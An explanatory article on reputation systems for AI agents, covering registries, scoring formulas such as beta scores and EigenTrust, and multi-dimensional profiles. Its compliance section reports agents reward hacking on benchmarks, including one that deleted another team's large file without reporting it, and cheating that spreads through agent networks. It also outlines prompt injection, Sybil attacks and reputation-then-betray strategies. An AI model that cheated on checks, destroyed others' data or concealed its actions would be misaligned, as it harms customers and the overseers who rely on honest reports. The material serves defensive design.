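# Reputation systems for AI agents and the automatic restriction of agents with low scores

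## What is a reputation system, and why build one for AI agents?

A reputation system collects reports on how the members of a market or network have behaved, combines them into a shared record, and shows that record to anyone deciding whether to deal with them. Buyers on eBay have used one since the 1990s. Developers and researchers are now building similar systems for AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that pursue a task over several steps, using tools or dealing with other parties. Some proposals also tie an agent's permissions to its reputation score. An agent whose score falls would face first a warning, then a cap on the value of its transactions, and eventually suspension or exclusion. This approach, in which limits tighten as a score falls and loosen as it recovers, is called graduated restriction.

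Suppose a small furniture maker in Portugal receives a forty-page supply contract in Korean, and its purchasing agent must find another agent to translate it by the end of the day. A directory lists several hundred candidates, all unknown to the company, and nearly all advertise legal expertise. The purchasing agent can easily compare prices and delivery times, but it will struggle to judge quality, because a clause that puts the liability for late delivery on the wrong party reads as smoothly as a correct one. The mistake may surface only when a shipment is late. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats this problem as a general feature of delegated work. The hirer needs to know little about the worker if the result is easy to check, as with formal verification of code. When checking is hard, the hirer needs either a worker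 it has grounds to rely on or expensive supervision.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, whom others can hold to account for it. The purchasing agent's principal is the furniture maker, and the translation agent's is the firm that runs it. Each agent also needs an identity, a lasting identifier to which a record can be attached. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that a name or a wallet address is not enough, and that an identity should link the operator, the service's address, the model or software version, the authority over a wallet, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour. This is demanding because the model behind a name can change overnight, which is also the main basis for the objection that an agent cannot have a reputation at all. A rater is any person, company or other agent that reports how a dealing went.

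Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation from trust. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of an agent's conduct, while trust is a hirer's private belief about whether the agent can do a particular job as intended. Each hirer sets its own threshold for relying on an agent, so two hirers can read the same record and reasonably make different decisions. Imagine that the translation agent has 1,900 good ratings, almost all for product manuals. A restaurant that wants its menu in Portuguese may hire it at once, while the furniture maker declines because it has a year's supply at risk.

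### From conduct to the next deal

A reputation system works as a loop. After the translation agent delivers its work, the purchasing agent reports on it, perhaps on punctuality straight away and on accuracy once a lawyer has gone through the liability clauses. The system combines this report with earlier ones into a score, which the next company with a Korean contract checks before hiring. The agent's conduct in that deal can then be reported too. Some systems score different dimensions of conduct separately, such as reliability and compliance, and these scores together make up an agent's reputation profile.

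The loop informs customers about differences in skill that a stranger cannot see, and it punishes misconduct. A translation agent capable of careful work might pass the contract to a cheaper model and pocket the difference, and the customer might not notice for weeks. If later customers hear of it, the agent loses future fees. Tomašev and colleagues call reputation an intangible asset because damage to it limits what an agent can earn. Human sellers face the same incentive on eBay, where a good record can raise the price that buyers will pay.

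A record of clumsy translations warns customers regardless of what the translator wants, but it works as a punishment only if somebody responds to the prospect of lost income. For a software agent, that somebody is often the principal, who collects the fees and can change the model, rewrite the instructions or withdraw the service. A reputation system that cannot connect an agent to its principal may therefore inform customers quite well but deter very little.

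The loop also depends on conditions that an open network may not meet. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, name three: raters report honestly, identities last long enough for history to matter, and agents deal repeatedly and value their future business. A Sybil attack breaks the first condition, because one party creates many identities to gain influence, for example by inventing two hundred customers who praise its translation agent. Whitewashing breaks the second, because the operator of an agent with a bad record drops that identity and returns under a new one. Defences against whitewashing tend to worsen a third problem, the cold start, in which a newcomer cannot get hired without a record or build a record without being hired. If customers treat every unknown agent as a possible whitewasher, honest newcomers find it even harder to get hired.

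A reputation system can also penalize the wrong party. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a dependable agent may carry out a malicious instruction from a human and then lose reputation for it. They want market audits to distinguish harmful instructions from an agent's failure to carry out instructions properly, which requires a record of the instructions as well as the outcome.

### Other grounds for relying on a stranger

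Reputation is one of several ways to make a deal between strangers safe enough to enter. Hu and Rong compare six of them.

| Mechanism | What the hirer relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | The agent's own profile of its skills and policies | Nobody has checked it |
| Certificate | A signed statement from an issuer, such as an auditor | It can lag behind the agent's behaviour |
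| Cryptographic proof | Evidence that a particular computation took place | It is costly and needs a task that can be specified exactly |
| Deposit | Money that the agent loses after misconduct | Someone must establish fault reliably |
| Reputation | Reports from earlier dealings | It builds slowly and false reports can distort it |
| Hard constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can reach or do | It makes the agent less useful |

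The translation job shows why none of the other five makes reputation redundant. Self-descriptions are easy to produce and help the purchasing agent list candidates, but a language model can overstate its own competence without anyone intending to deceive. A certificate in legal translation is better evidence, because no prompt can produce a third party's valid signature. But it describes the agent only as it was on the day of the examination. If the operator replaces the model a month later, the certificate may remain valid until it expires or the issuer revokes it.

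Cryptographic proof could show that the translation agent ran the advertised program on this document, and some forms could do so without exposing the contract's terms. But it could not show whether the program chose the right Portuguese word for an indemnity. Hu and Rong describe the general problem as a difference between integrity and alignment, since an agent can prove that it followed a procedure exactly even when the procedure itself was bad.

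With a deposit, or stake, the translation agent puts up money and loses some or all of it if misconduct is proven, a penalty called slashing. This lets an unknown agent show commitment before it has any history. But an arbiter has to decide whether a doubtful clause is misconduct, an honest slip or a defensible reading. A deposit also deters only agents that would gain less from cheating than they would lose, and large deposits keep out agents whose principals have little money. The furniture maker could instead use constraints, such as removing names and prices from the document and denying the agent access to its other files. These would limit the damage from a leak but would not improve the translation.

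Reputation covers part of what is left. It can reflect judgements of quality that no formal test captures, and it is updated as an agent changes. Its main limitation is that it is based on past behaviour. Hu and Rong stress that it cannot prevent a first catastrophe, and that an agent (or its operator) may build a good name on small jobs to betray a customer on a large one. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, where an attacker plants text that the model follows as an instruction. A translation agent with a spotless record could encounter such text in the next document it opens.

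*Inter-Agent Trust Models* therefore concludes that no single mechanism is enough. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) supports that view by separating the things a party may need to trust: the participant, the chain of authority behind it, the information exchanged, the joint process and the record made afterwards. A rating of the translation agent is mostly about the participant, and is not evidence that the purchasing agent had permission to share the contract.

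How much weight reputation should carry depends on how much harm an error could do. For read-only jobs with negligible stakes, Hu and Rong would let reputation guide the choice of agent without barring any. For small, reversible payments, a minimum score could help lift the caps on an agent still on probation. For consequential actions, they would use scores only to rank agents, never to replace proof. Tomašev and colleagues give reputation a larger role. In their framework, highly reputed agents work with minimal intervention, and a score above a threshold can bring standing permissions for routine tasks. In fields such as healthcare, however, they also want permissions limited to the task at hand and, where appropriate, human approval. Both positions rest on design reasoning rather than experiments. Hu and Rong's more cautious approach seems better for actions that are hard to undo, because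 prompt injection can make an agent depart from its past conduct without any warning in its record.

### Marketplaces and registries in 2026

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google started, lets agents find one another and exchange messages about tasks. x402, which the crypto exchange Coinbase leads, lets an agent pay for a service within an ordinary web request. None of these protocols determines which counterparty an agent should choose, as Singh (2026) observes in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy.

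A company that runs a marketplace can help with that choice by keeping the records itself. The crypto exchange OKX launched such a marketplace, OKX AI, in beta on 30 June 2026, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026). Builders list agents with their services and prices, and agents can also post tasks for others. Buyers pay instantly for each call to a standardised service, while payment for complex work is held in escrow until the worker delivers. Each agent has one persistent identity, and both kinds of work count towards its reputation. This should help a newcomer build a reputation quickly. But unless the score takes difficulty into account, an agent could bid for a forty-page contract with a reputation based on thousands of trivial jobs. Tomašev and colleagues warn that easy tasks can inflate reputations in this way.

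OKX began with a closed test of 50 early service providers (Castro, *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers*, 2026). The company does not rely on reputation alone, and is also applying its exchange's fraud detection and compliance systems to the marketplace (The Paypers, *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact*). In November 2026, the software company Atomicwork launched a marketplace of certified "AI coworkers" for corporate IT and security teams (Dotson, *Atomicwork launches certified AI coworker marketplace for enterprise IT and security*, 2026).

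When one company holds the records, an agent that moves elsewhere may have to leave its history behind. ERC-8004 is meant to keep the records where no single party controls them. It is a draft standard for Ethereum, a public blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025, and the standard went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026 (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*). It does not set prices or handle payments, and its developers describe it as infrastructure rather than a marketplace (Biometric Update, *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*). The design has three registries.

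The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token, the same type used for digital collectibles. The token points to a file with the agent's name, a description, the addresses where others can reach it, and the kinds of evidence it offers about its trustworthiness. Owners can sell these tokens, and Singh warns that the reputation goes with them, so a buyer can acquire a clean history that somebody else earned.

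The Reputation Registry holds the ratings. After receiving the translation, the purchasing agent could post a number, up to two tags naming what the number measures, and a link to a fuller account, which may include an x402 payment receipt. It could later revoke the rating, but the entry would stay visible. Anyone may attach a response, for instance to show that the translation agent gave a refund. An earlier version of the specification on Ethereum's site required the rated agent to authorise each rater in advance. The deployed version dropped that step, so anyone except the agent's owner and operators can rate it.

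The Validation Registry is for stronger evidence. The translation agent could ask an independent validator to check its work and return a result from 0 to 100. This registry is not in official use on any main network. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it on test networks only, and Singh reported in September that its developers had pulled it back for rework. Under the specification, security should rise with the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to a medical diagnosis, and independent checks were meant to serve the upper end of that range. Without them, the system operating today is mainly suited to low-stakes tasks.

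Even so, registrations have grown quickly. Xiong and colleagues counted more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains by 13 May 2026, though they found that most entries were placeholders and that coordinated fake raters were common. At the end of November, the tracking site ASPERN counted about 2.36 million registrations across the chains it follows. Only about 237,000 of those agents had received any rating, and 92% of the rated agents had exactly one rater. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) describes two newer draft standards, both from October, that address other needs, namely group decisions and the discovery of agents.

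ERC-8004's Reputation Registry also stores ratings and offers simple summaries of them, but it computes no official score. Singh traces this choice to early discussion of the proposal, in which participants argued that a single score would encourage gaming and tend towards monopoly. The furniture maker's agent would have to interpret the ratings itself or use a service that does so, and two such services could score the same translation agent quite differently.

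## How is a reputation score calculated and kept up to date?

ERC-8004 stores ratings without an official score, so any service that ranks its agents has to choose a formula. Scoring agents by the share of jobs that went well would give an agent with one good report out of one a score of 100%, ranking it above an agent that satisfied 90 customers out of 100. Many of the formulas that researchers now propose for AI agents start from a correction for this problem that *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) developed for online commerce.

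### From reports to a score

Suppose the translation agent has some fixed but unknown probability q of doing a job well. Before any reports arrive, the beta system treats every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The agent then completes some jobs, with r successes and s failures. For a given q, the probability of that exact sequence is q^r × (1 − q)^s. Values of q that make the record likely gain weight and the others lose it, so the updated curve over q is proportional to the same expression. Statisticians call this curve a beta distribution, with parameters r + 1 and s + 1. Its average is the agent's score:

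score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record, so an agent with no history scores 0.5. The imaginary reports matter less as real ones accumulate.

| Successes | Score | Range containing q with 95% probability | Probability that q is above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 | 20% |
| 1 of 1 | 0.67 | 0.16 to 0.99 | 36% |
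| 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.59 to 0.98 | 68% |
| 90 of 100 | 0.89 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 99% |

The last column shows why a score should be shown with the amount of evidence behind it. Suppose the furniture maker wants a translator that succeeds at least 80% of the time. The agents with 9 of 10 and 90 of 100 both score above 80%, but there is nearly a one-in-three chance that the first falls short of the requirement, against about one in a hundred for the second. This matters a great deal on ERC-8004, where most rated agents have only one rater. A single favourable report gives a score of 0.67, which is compatible with almost any level of competence.

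*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) expresses the amount of evidence as a second number, the probability that q lies within a chosen margin of the score. With a margin of 0.1, this confidence is 27% after one success in one job, 67% after nine successes in ten jobs, and above 99% after ninety in a hundred. It is simpler to require a minimum number of reports. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, assigns agents to tiers using both their beta score and their number of interactions.

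A count of reports can still overstate the evidence. Jøsang and Ismail pool feedback from different raters by adding up their successes and failures, which is valid only if the reports are independent. If fifty customers all sent the translation agent the same standard contract, their fifty reports provide about as much evidence as one.

A report can also be partly positive and partly negative. A punctual but clumsy translation could add 0.7 to r and 0.3 to s. The sum of these numbers is the report's weight, which Jøsang and Ismail suggest making larger for more valuable transactions. If a menu had a weight of 0.01 and a supply contract a weight of 1, a thousand menus would add only as much evidence as ten contracts, so building a reputation on trivial jobs would take much longer.

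### Letting old reports fade

The translation agent introduced earlier had 1,900 good ratings. Suppose it has no bad ones, and its operator switches to a cheaper model that ruins the next ten contracts. The score drops only from 1,901/1,902, or almost exactly 1, to 1,901/1,912, or about 0.99. The formula averages the ratings of both models because it assumes that q never changes. Teacy and colleagues made the same assumption in TRAVOS and acknowledged that it is often unsafe.

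Jøsang and Ismail address this problem with a forgetting factor, a number λ between 0 and 1. Each time a new report arrives, the system multiplies the old r and s by λ, then adds the new report. With λ = 0.9, the latest report counts for 1, the one before it for 0.9, the one before that for 0.81, and so on. These weights add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so even a very long record counts as only about ten observations.

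An agent that has long succeeded 90% of the time has faded totals of around r = 9 and s = 1, which give a score of 10/12, or 0.83. If it then fails ten times in a row, each failure shrinks r by a tenth, to 9 × 0.9^10 = 3.14, while s grows to 6.86. The score falls to 4.14/12, or about 0.34. Without forgetting, ten failures would only lower the score of an agent with 90 successes in 100 attempts from 0.89 to 0.81. It would take 81 consecutive failures to bring that score below 0.5, compared with six for the first agent under a factor of 0.9.

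The drawback is that luck has more influence on the score. The table compares three settings for an agent with a 90% success rate. The first row assumes 100 past jobs, and the other two assume a record long enough for the faded totals to settle.

| Forgetting factor | Evidence kept | Usual score | After one failure | After ten failures | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | All 100 reports | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.81 | Approaches 1 |
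| 0.98 | About 50 reports | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | About 10 reports | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.92 |

With a factor of 0.9, a marketplace that suspended agents scoring below 0.8 would repeatedly suspend an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, because of ordinary bad luck. The last column shows that a low factor also limits the score that even a flawless agent can reach. If a marketplace combined a factor of 0.9 with a minimum score of 0.95, it would exclude every agent.

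Jøsang and Ismail recommend choosing the forgetting factor according to how quickly the rated party is likely to change. This is hard to apply to AI agents, which may behave consistently for months and then change completely when the operator replaces the model. With a constant factor, old reports lose weight too quickly before the replacement and too slowly after it. If the agent's identity record includes the model version, it would make more sense to discount old reports slowly while the version stays the same and cut their weight sharply when it changes.

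Forgetting can also depend on time instead of new reports. *Deliberative Curation* uses time decay so that an old reputation does not give an agent permanent authority. If time decay were added to the formula above, an idle agent's score would drift back towards 0.5. This is reasonable for an agent whose good record is out of date, but an agent with a score of 0.2 could improve it by doing nothing.

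Beta scores with forgetting can work when language models supply the reports. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated a series of projects while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. After each negotiation, every agent counted the cooperative and obstructive acts of the others, and a fixed rule converted those counts into scores between 1/12 and 11/12. These scores reliably identified the saboteur with every model tested, but accurate scores alone did not significantly increase the number of agreements. Across the scoring methods compared, agreement rates rose only when the agents also received instructions on how to use the scores, and then by up to 23 percentage points.

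### Simpler averages and heavier penalties

Many systems use an exponential average, which needs only one stored number:

new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × latest result

The latest result is 1 for a success, 0 for a failure, or a value in between. With λ = 0.9, an agent's score falls from 0.9 to 0.31 after ten failures, close to the 0.34 from the beta formula. The two scores are close because, once a record is long, the beta score with forgetting is the same average, pulled slightly towards 0.5 by the two imaginary reports.

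The methods differ mainly in how they treat newcomers. A first success raises a beta score from 0.5 to 0.67, because there is no other evidence, but raises an exponential average only to 0.55, because each new report gets the same weight whether it is the first or the thousandth. A newcomer and a veteran that fails half its jobs can also both have an average of 0.5, so a system that uses the average should store the number of reports separately.

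*DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) adds two penalties to an exponential average. The first grows with the share of tasks the agent has failed over its whole history, so old failures still have some effect on the score after they have faded from the average. The second grows with recent warning signs, such as late delivery or failed checks. *DART* reports five simulated runs of 150 tasks each, with 19 agents. Assigning tasks by skill alone gave a success rate of 89.1%. Adding reputation raised it to 90.4%, and the full system, which also balanced workloads, paid incentives and detected anomalies, reached 93.3%. Results varied by about two percentage points between runs, so the gain from reputation alone could be chance.

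Another approach is to count each failure more heavily than each success. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) does this with a penalty weight ω (omega). A success adds 1 to the faded total a, a failure adds ω to the faded total b, and the score is a/(a + b). For an agent with success rate q, the score settles at

q / (q + ω(1 − q))

With ω = 3, the score of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, and the score of one that succeeds 30% of the time settles at about 0.13. If the forgetting factor is 0.9, a single failure lowers the first agent's score from 0.75 to 0.59, while a single success would raise it only to 0.77. After the failure, the agent needs seven successes in a row to return to 0.75.

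The usual argument for this asymmetry is that a bad deal often costs more than a good deal earns. Apart from the effect of the starting values, though, the penalty weight only triples b, so the odds of success that the score implies are always a third of the unweighted odds. The 90% agent's odds of nine to one become three to one. The ranking of agents stays the same, and recovery after a failure takes seven successes with or without the weight. A hirer could make the same decisions by using the unweighted score with a higher threshold.

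The weight does matter if the threshold stays the same. A minimum score of 0.8 normally requires a success rate of 80%, but with ω = 3 it requires 92%. It seems better to keep the ordinary score and set a strict threshold, because the score then remains a readable estimate of how often the agent succeeds. A system could make failures matter for longer by letting them fade more slowly than successes, which would change the ranking.

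### Weighing the raters

So far every report has counted equally. Jøsang and Ismail also offer a version that discounts each report according to the rater's own reputation. A single favourable report counts as 0.63 of a success if the rater has five good reports and no bad ones, 0.29 if the rater has three of each, and nothing if the rater has no record.

The translation agent's score depends on its customers' scores, which depend on the scores of the agents that rated them. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) presents a way to solve this circular problem by calculating all the scores together. The method was designed to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks, where computers download directly from one another.

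Each agent i first subtracts its bad dealings with agent j from its good ones and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides by the total across all the agents it has rated, which gives c_ij, the share of its praise that goes to j. Because each agent's shares add up to 1, a rater cannot gain influence by handing out enormous ratings. The algorithm then repeats one calculation until the scores stop changing:

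t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

- t is the list of all agents' scores, which add up to 1. The t on the right holds the scores from the last round, and the t on the left holds the new ones.
- C is the table of all the shares c_ij, with one row for each rater. Cᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so that multiplying by it gives each agent the praise it receives, weighted by the scores of those who praise it.
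- p is a list of starting trust. It is divided among a few agents that the system's designers already trust, and is zero for everyone else.
- a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the total trust returns to those pre-trusted agents in every round.

In this example, four agents, A, B, X and Y, all buy from and sell to others. A is the furniture maker's purchasing agent, and the designers have pre-trusted it. A has had good dealings only with B. B gives nine-tenths of its praise to A and one-tenth to X, which once did a small job well. X and Y praise only each other.

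Let a = 0.2 and start with all the trust at A. In the first round, 80% of A's trust moves to B and 20% returns to A, so A has 0.2 and B has 0.8. In the second round, B passes on 0.64 of its 0.8, with 0.576 going to A and 0.064 to X. B receives 0.16 from A, and A also gets its guaranteed 0.2. The scores are now 0.776 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.064 for X. As the rounds continue, they settle at the values in the last column below. The second column shows the scores with no pre-trusted agents if all four start with equal trust.

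| Agent | No pre-trusted agents (a = 0) | A pre-trusted, a = 0.1 | A pre-trusted, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| B | 0 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| X and Y together | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Without pre-trusted agents, X and Y end up with all the trust, because in each round a little of B's trust reaches X and none comes back. Kamvar and colleagues explain this as a random walk, in which a person moves from agent to agent by following recommendations and visits the best-regarded agents most often. Once this person reaches X or Y, every recommendation leads to the other one. With a pre-trusted set, the person can leave, because at each step they jump back to A with probability a.

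The exit also limits how much the colluders can gain by praising each other. In each round X receives about 0.03 of the total trust from B. Passing trust back and forth multiplies that inflow by 1/a, which is five when a = 0.2 and ten when a = 0.1. Both colluders would end with a score of zero if B had never praised X, because their praise for each other only multiplies trust that comes from outside the pair.

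A larger value of a therefore weakens collusion, but it also makes the scores depend more on which agents the designers chose to trust at the start. If they had mistakenly divided the starting trust equally between A and X, the colluders' share at a = 0.2 would rise from 15% to 58%. *Deliberative Curation*, which combines EigenTrust with beta scores, suggests using agents that administrators have endorsed as the trusted set. Even a network without a central owner therefore needs somebody to choose which agents to trust at the start.

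Kamvar and colleagues' simulations support the basic mechanism. When 40% of the computers formed a colluding group, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Most of the remaining fakes came from honest users' own mistakes. The colluders did better when some supplied only genuine files and used the reputation they earned to recommend others that supplied only fakes. They then needed 400 genuine uploads to produce 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when each colluder mixed genuine and fake files. This strategy works because EigenTrust treats good suppliers as honest raters.

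EigenTrust scores are also hard to use as thresholds. They are shares of a fixed total, so B's 0.38 does not mean that B succeeds 38% of the time, and in a network of a thousand agents the average score is 0.001. An agent with a terrible record can score zero, just like a newcomer. To ease the cold start, Kamvar and colleagues kept a 10% chance of choosing a supplier with a score of zero. A beta score is much better suited to a rule such as "suspend below 0.6", and *Deliberative Curation* bases its tiers on the beta-score part of its system.

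A single score for all kinds of work can be worse than none. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) simulated colluding agents that earned trust on one topic and exploited it on another. Attacks succeeded 38% of the time with ordinary EigenTrust, compared with 22% when agents chose partners at random. Running EigenTrust separately for each topic lowered the rate to 22%, no better than choosing at random. The paper's version, which carried only verified evidence across topics and also confiscated cheats' deposits, reduced it to 3%. *TrustFlow* (2026) also uses a set of scores by topic instead of a single number.

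### Checking reports against experience

TRAVOS judges raters by how accurate their past reports turned out to be, rather than assuming that good suppliers are honest raters. An agent asks others only when its own experience leaves its confidence below a set minimum. Suppose a rater tells the purchasing agent that a translator succeeds about 70% of the time. The purchasing agent checks how jobs turned out when this rater gave similar figures in the past. If about 70% of them succeeded, the report keeps most of its weight. If not, TRAVOS moves the report towards a flat curve, which represents no information.

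Teacy and colleagues tested this with 20 raters. Reports from others improved the estimates even when half the raters lied, but the agents needed more than ten past dealings with each rater before they could discount the liars properly. When all 20 lied, the estimates were worse than assuming 0.5 for everyone. The method therefore suits marketplaces where the same raters appear repeatedly, but it would help little with an agent whose only rater is a stranger.

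*FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) deals with sparse evidence by combining four sources: the agent's own experience, reports from witnesses, known relationships such as a shared owner, and references that the rated agent supplies. A translation agent, for example, will present its best references, so they probably exaggerate its quality, but a new customer can get them immediately. FIRE gives each source a reliability value based on how many ratings it contains and how much they disagree. In simulations that assumed everyone reported honestly, agents using FIRE gained about 40% more from their dealings than agents using SPORAS, an older reputation model. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) applies similar ideas to language models. Its agents check one another's messages directly, test the credibility of second-hand reports, and combine both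 in beta distributions.

Even accurate reports cannot show that a reliable agent is about to betray its customers. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents that answer the same question, debate it and combine their answers. Some of the attackers behaved well until they had a strong reputation and then submitted wrong answers. Its method bases each agent's weight on its current answer as well as its reputation, and limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model. On mathematics problems under various attacks, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 54% for the best of seven alternatives, which included beta scores and EigenTrust. The method depends partly on comparing several answers. The furniture maker normally buys only one translation, so it would have to pay for a second to get the same kind of check.

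## What should an agent's profile measure?

A formula can combine successes and failures into a score, but someone first has to decide what counts as a success. Suppose the translation agent delivers an accurate contract two hours early, but it pasted the whole text into an outside service that the furniture maker had forbidden it to use. Rating the job a success would hide the breach, while rating it a failure would make a skilled translator look incompetent. A reputation profile avoids this choice by scoring different qualities separately. It could, for example, measure reliability (whether the agent finishes jobs as agreed, on time and consistently), compliance (whether it follows the rules while doing so) and innovativeness (whether it finds new approaches that prove useful).

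In *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, Dey and Viradecha (2026) audited Agentverse, a platform with more than 36,000 registered agents. Its search results gave customers only a star rating and a count of past interactions. Dey and Viradecha propose separate scores for reliability, quality, safety and speed.

### Reliability

Completion and timeliness are the easiest to observe. The marketplace's records show when the customer placed the order, when the file arrived and whether the customer released the payment. This evidence is available within minutes of delivery and doesn't depend on anybody's opinion. But if the file is a contract, for example, the customer may pay before a lawyer has read the liability clauses. A marketplace could record a provisional success at delivery and let the customer revise it for the next few months.

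An agent can also look punctual by setting easy deadlines. *Task Delegation using Experience-Based Multi-Dimensional Trust* (Griffiths, 2005) defines timeliness as the likelihood that an agent finishes no later than expected. By that definition, an agent that promises a translation in five days and takes four is more timely than one that promises it in 24 hours and takes 25. The profile should therefore show typical delivery times next to the share of deadlines met.

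Consistency is harder to judge because it takes repeated observations of similar work. Two translation agents might each succeed on 90% of jobs, with one failing at random and the other failing only on scanned documents, but every time it gets one. The second agent is much easier to use safely, since customers can send it text files instead, but its average doesn't show this. A single customer rarely buys enough translations to notice the pattern. The marketplace could find it by grouping reports from many customers, and a tester could find it sooner by submitting the same few documents several times. One weakness of repeated tests is that an agent that makes the same mistake every time counts as perfectly consistent.

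### Compliance

The furniture maker sees the finished translation but not what the agent did to produce it. Evidence of compliance therefore has to come from logs of the agent's actions, audits of those logs, or tests that give the agent a chance to break a rule. An agent can have a clean record only because nobody has checked its conduct. The operator often controls the logs and has a reason to leave out embarrassing entries, so it is better for the marketplace or an auditor to keep its own copy. Logs are available immediately, but an audit may take weeks, and a leaked contract might not be discovered for years.

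Language models make it easier to check how an agent behaved. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses one to read all of an agent's reasoning and actions and mark any cheating. AISI compared the model's labels with cases that people had identified by hand, and it treats the model's counts of cheating as lower bounds because the model can miss some. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect cheating on programming tasks: tests hidden from the agent, an AI judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. Many breaches in commercial work are less clear than an edited test file, so the same judge might do worse at deciding, for example, whether an agent shared more of a contract than it needed to.

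The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, shows how much models differ on the same tests. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to pass a check instead of doing the task. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and didn't report it. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that rates of reward hacking ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

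Even the lowest of these rates matters for an agent that works all day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If each of 100 jobs offered a similar, independent opportunity, an agent with a rate of 0.8% would have a 55% chance (1 − 0.992^100) of cheating at least once. At 4.1%, the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the chance would be 98%.

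Ruling out rare misconduct also takes a lot of checking. An auditor who examines 30 random jobs and finds no violations can be 95% confident only that the agent breaks the rules in fewer than about one job in ten. Lowering that limit to one job in a hundred would take about 300 jobs without a violation. After the first 30, the beta formula would give the agent a compliance score of 31/32, or 0.97, which looks much more reassuring than it should.

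Gray Swan's figures describe models, whereas customers hire deployed agents. The translation agent is a model plus its operator's instructions, tools and data, and any of these can change how it behaves. Mantas Mazeika of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, who helped develop a second cheating benchmark, *CheatBench* (2026), told IT Brew that an instruction as simple as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating (*This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*). The choice of test also matters, so a marketplace shouldn't mix results from the two benchmarks. On *CheatBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 11% of cases and the next most honest model in 39%. *CheatBench* warns that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the particular opportunities to cheat that the benchmark's designers had planted.

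An agent's surroundings can affect its behaviour more than its instructions do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat. An agent's compliance score therefore partly reflects the group it was in when it was scored, and may not hold when the agent joins a different group.

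A model's test results are still useful for an agent with no history of its own. A marketplace could show them as a compliance score clearly labelled as provisional, and give them less weight as evidence about the deployed agent accumulates.

### Innovativeness

An innovative result has to be both new and useful, and these need separate tests. A common measure of novelty comes from novelty search, a method in evolutionary computing that rewards programs for behaving differently from earlier ones. Suppose the furniture maker hires a design agent to find a better way to pack a chair. Software first represents each design as a list of numbers, so that similar designs lie close together. It then measures how far the new design is from every earlier one in an archive, and averages the k smallest distances:

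novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

With k = 3, a slight variation on the usual box might have distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from its nearest neighbours, which average to a novelty of 0.2. A folding sleeve with distances of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would score 0.8. But if the archive holds one very unusual design and an agent copies it exactly, the copy's distances might be 0, 0.8 and 0.9. It would then score 0.57, almost three times as much as the slight variation. Setting k to 1 would give the copy a score of zero, but it would also lower the score of any original design that resembled a single earlier one. A simple fix is to reject near-duplicates before calculating the average.

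Measuring novelty alone would reward useless designs. A box with random dimensions would be unlike any sensible design and could outscore the folding sleeve. The system should therefore count novelty only when a design passes an independent test of usefulness, such as whether the chair survives a drop and the packaging costs less than before. Multiplying a novelty score by a usefulness score would be weaker, because a very strange design could score well despite being barely useful.

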